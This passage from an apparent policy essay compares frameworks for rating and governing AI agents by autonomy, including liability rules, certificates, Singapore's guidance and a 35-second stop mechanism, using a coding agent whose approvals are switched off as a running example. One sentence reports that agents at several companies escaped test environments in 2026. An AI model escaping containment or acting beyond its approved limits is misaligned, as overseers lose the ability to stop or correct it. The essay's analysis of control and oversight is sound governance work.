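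C4 makes A4 the highest level available, so the reviewer next considers whether the risk at A4 is acceptable. At that level nobody would check individual repairs, and a bad one could corrupt other data that depends on it. The company decided this was too risky and chose A3, where a person monitors the results, approves consequential repairs and can reverse them. Staff can also check the agent's output against independent records. The company could also have chosen A2, where the agent would only recommend repairs. If even A1 had been too risky, the company would have had to redesign the agent.

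Another ExxonMobil agent helps engineers who review about 20,000 oilfield reports a year. Its capability level is C3, but it only advises (A2) because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

The data agent consists of a supervisor and several smaller agents, each of which is only at C3. Zheng and colleagues rate the combined system at C4 because its ability to pursue a larger goal comes from how the parts work together. A regulator who rated each part separately would miss that ability.

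The method gives the bus company a clear rating, perhaps C4 and A3. But Friday's session ran at A4, and the programmer needed no permission to start it. An allowed level limits an agent only if the software enforces it. The company also rates its own agent, and outsiders may be unable to check the rating.

### Risk tiers that include autonomy

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including human supervision, reversibility, the sensitivity of its data and how many people a mistake could affect. An agent goes in the top tier if it scores 3 on any dimension or has the highest of the five autonomy levels, so low scores elsewhere can't offset a dangerous feature. The framework also uses an average score to separate the lower two tiers, but this never changes the result, because any agent with an average of 1.5 or more must already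 have at least one score of 2.

A coding assistant with access to a live system should be in the top tier, even if a person approves every command. Under this rule, the bus company gains nothing from a token reviewer, but nothing from a good one either. A system of several agents takes the highest tier of any of its members. The paper acknowledges that the result describes an agent at one point in time and that users may score the same agent differently. In its example, an agent that makes purchases and payments gets the lowest score for authority to act, although the scoring guide gives the highest score to agents that can execute full transactions. With the highest score, the agent would move from the middle tier to the top.

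*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues against building AGI and classifies AI by its autonomy, generality and intelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) assigns systems to tiers by how many of these three properties they have to a high degree.

| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
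| 0 | Strong in none of the three | No requirement | No requirement |
| 1 | Strong in one | No requirement | National authorities audit its safety |
| 2 | Strong in two | The developer registers with a national authority | Authorities approve a numerical limit on the risk of major harm |
| 3 | Strong in all three | An authority approves a safety and security plan | Authorities certify a formal proof that it meets its specifications, including controllability and a kill-switch that nobody can remove |
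| 4 | More than 10^27 FLOPs in training, or 10^20 a second in use | Prohibited until countries agree otherwise | Prohibited until countries agree otherwise |

A simple financial trading bot counts as strongly autonomous but is in tier 1 because it is neither general nor especially intelligent. A general model that matches human experts but only answers questions is in tier 2, and giving it tools to act alone could move it to tier 3. The scheme therefore accounts for risks that come from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence.

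However, its definition of strong autonomy treats autonomy as a kind of capability, because it covers a system that is *able* to do long tasks without significant human oversight. The bus company's agent would be in tier 3 on both Monday and Friday, and the law would require a formal proof before anyone could use it. The Future of Life Institute wrote that AI "may soon" be able to produce software with such proofs, so the tier would probably effectively ban this kind of agent at first.

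### Certificates that other agents can read

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates to add an outside check. A government institute, a charity or a company could issue them, and each agent would carry its certificate in its metadata, where other agents could read it. Someone combining agents from different developers could then predict how they would behave together. Agents at the lowest level of autonomy would all wait for instructions, while agents at the highest level might communicate so rarely that the system would be hard to steer or audit.

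A level 4 certificate would become wrong as soon as the programmer switched off approvals, so the issuer would have to certify the product at level 5 or insist on a version without that option. The issuer would also have to renew the certificate each time the agent gained a new tool. A company that updates its agent every week would therefore create a lot of work for the issuer, even with a faster check for minor changes.

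Feng and colleagues also point out that the top two levels may carry similar risks. An agent that can earn money on its own after one simple approval is not much safer than one that needs no approval. This argument is stronger when users approve 97% of requests.

| Scheme | Monday, when she approves every command | Friday, when nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | C4, within an A3 limit | C4, working at A4 and breaking the limit |
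| TrustX | Top tier | Top tier |
| Future of Life Institute | Tier 3 | Tier 3 |
| Autonomy certificate | Level 5, unless the product prevents her from switching off approvals | Level 5 |

### Singapore's guidance for companies that use agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched a governance framework for AI agents on 22 January 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) calls it the world's first specifically for AI agents. The framework asks organisations to assess and limit the risks in advance, make humans meaningfully accountable, set up technical controls and help end users act responsibly.

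The framework covers every organisation that deploys agents in Singapore, including those that buy agents from others. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, also emphasises that humans are ultimately accountable.

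This approach governs the deployment, and its main advantage is that responsibility stays the same when the setting changes. A bus company in Singapore would be accountable for its agent on Friday as well as on Monday. To limit the risks in advance, the company could give the agent a copy of the booking database instead of the live one, so that it could do little damage whichever setting the programmer chose. But a voluntary framework may have little effect on a company that ignores it until something goes wrong. The framework is at least easy to revise, and the authority issued an updated version on 20 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

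### Who pays when the user has little control

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), written in cooperation with the Ada Lovelace Institute, proposes moving liability from users to developers as users lose control, an approach modelled on British law for automated vehicles. It sorts agents into five levels by how broad their functions are, who decides when and how they act, and what outside systems they can reach. Users would bear most of the liability at the lowest levels and developers would bear more at the highest, where strict liability (liability without fault) might also be appropriate. The brief is not quite consistent about level 3, where the shift begins according to its summary but users remain responsible according to a later passage.

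The proposal would give developers a reason to build better controls. If a level 5 agent exposes its developer to more claims, the developer may prefer to sell a level 4 agent that asks before it spends money. The brief also suggests compulsory insurance like that for automated vehicles.

Interface recognises that the rule could also reward carelessness. If less control always meant less liability, the bus company's programmer could protect her employer by switching off approvals before she went home. Interface therefore wants users to remain responsible for choosing an agent carefully and overseeing it. It also notes that agents don't need official approval before use, as self-driving cars do in Britain, so users have no official assurance that an agent is safe to leave unsupervised.

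It may be more useful for a court to ask who removed the control. A coding agent's user can often extend what the agent may do without approval, whereas a car's passenger cannot change when the manufacturer and regulator allow the car to drive itself. If the programmer chose the bypass setting against the vendor's advice, her company should bear more of the loss, but the vendor should bear more if it made automatic approval the default and she never changed it. A log of who changed which setting, and when, would help the court decide who was responsible.

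### Whether autonomy has degrees

*Mind the Gap*, by Marcel Osmond and Thomas Jego, argues that any scale of autonomy for agents rests on a mistake. The authors think the difference between a chatbot and an agent is one of architecture. A chatbot generates text and stops. In an agent, a program runs the model in a loop:

1. The model generates text.
2. The program interprets the text as a command and carries it out on an outside system.
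3. The program gives the result back to the model, which generates more text.
4. The loop continues until the program reaches a stopping condition.

On this view, an advanced model that only writes text has no agency, while an older, smaller model running in a loop with permission to change a database has a great deal. Laws that refer to "varying levels of autonomy" put both systems on one scale and draw attention away from the agent's permissions and code. A law that defined agents by a high level on some scale could also exempt simpler agents that already use tools and act on their own.

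The point about where regulators should look is persuasive, since the bus company's inspector would learn more from the agent's database permissions than from its model's test scores. But agents can still differ in how much human control they are under, even if they all differ sharply from chatbots. The same loop ran on Monday and on Friday, but the number of commands that needed approval changed.

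The article's definition of autonomy supports this reply, because it describes autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step between the model's output and the execution of a command. A program can require that step for every command, for one in ten, or only for those that access the live database. A law could therefore use the loop to decide whether its rules for agents apply, and the degree of control to decide how strict they should be.

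*Mind the Gap* also goes too far in claiming that a developer's prompts, permissions and code strictly limit what an agent does. In 2026, agents at more than one company escaped test environments meant to contain them. A regulator therefore has to check both what the limits are and whether they work.

### A limit on how long stopping takes

Some properties of control are specific enough to write into a rule. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system is one of the safeguards set out in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It covers OpenAI's research computing jobs, including those in which agents work during training and evaluation. OpenAI designed it to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models if it goes down itself.

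The figure has a clear start, a clear end and a defined scope, so an inspector could order a halt without warning and time it. It does not depend on how capable the model is or the level of autonomy assigned to it. A rule for the bus company could require every agent, including those that other agents have started, to stop within a set time of an order from an authorised employee, at any hour.

But the 35 seconds start only when somebody decides to intervene, so they exclude the time it takes to notice a problem. Even with somebody watching, an agent that takes one action a second could take 35 more before it stopped. A single action may be enough to delete the booking table, so the company needs to require approval before that action or keep a recent backup.
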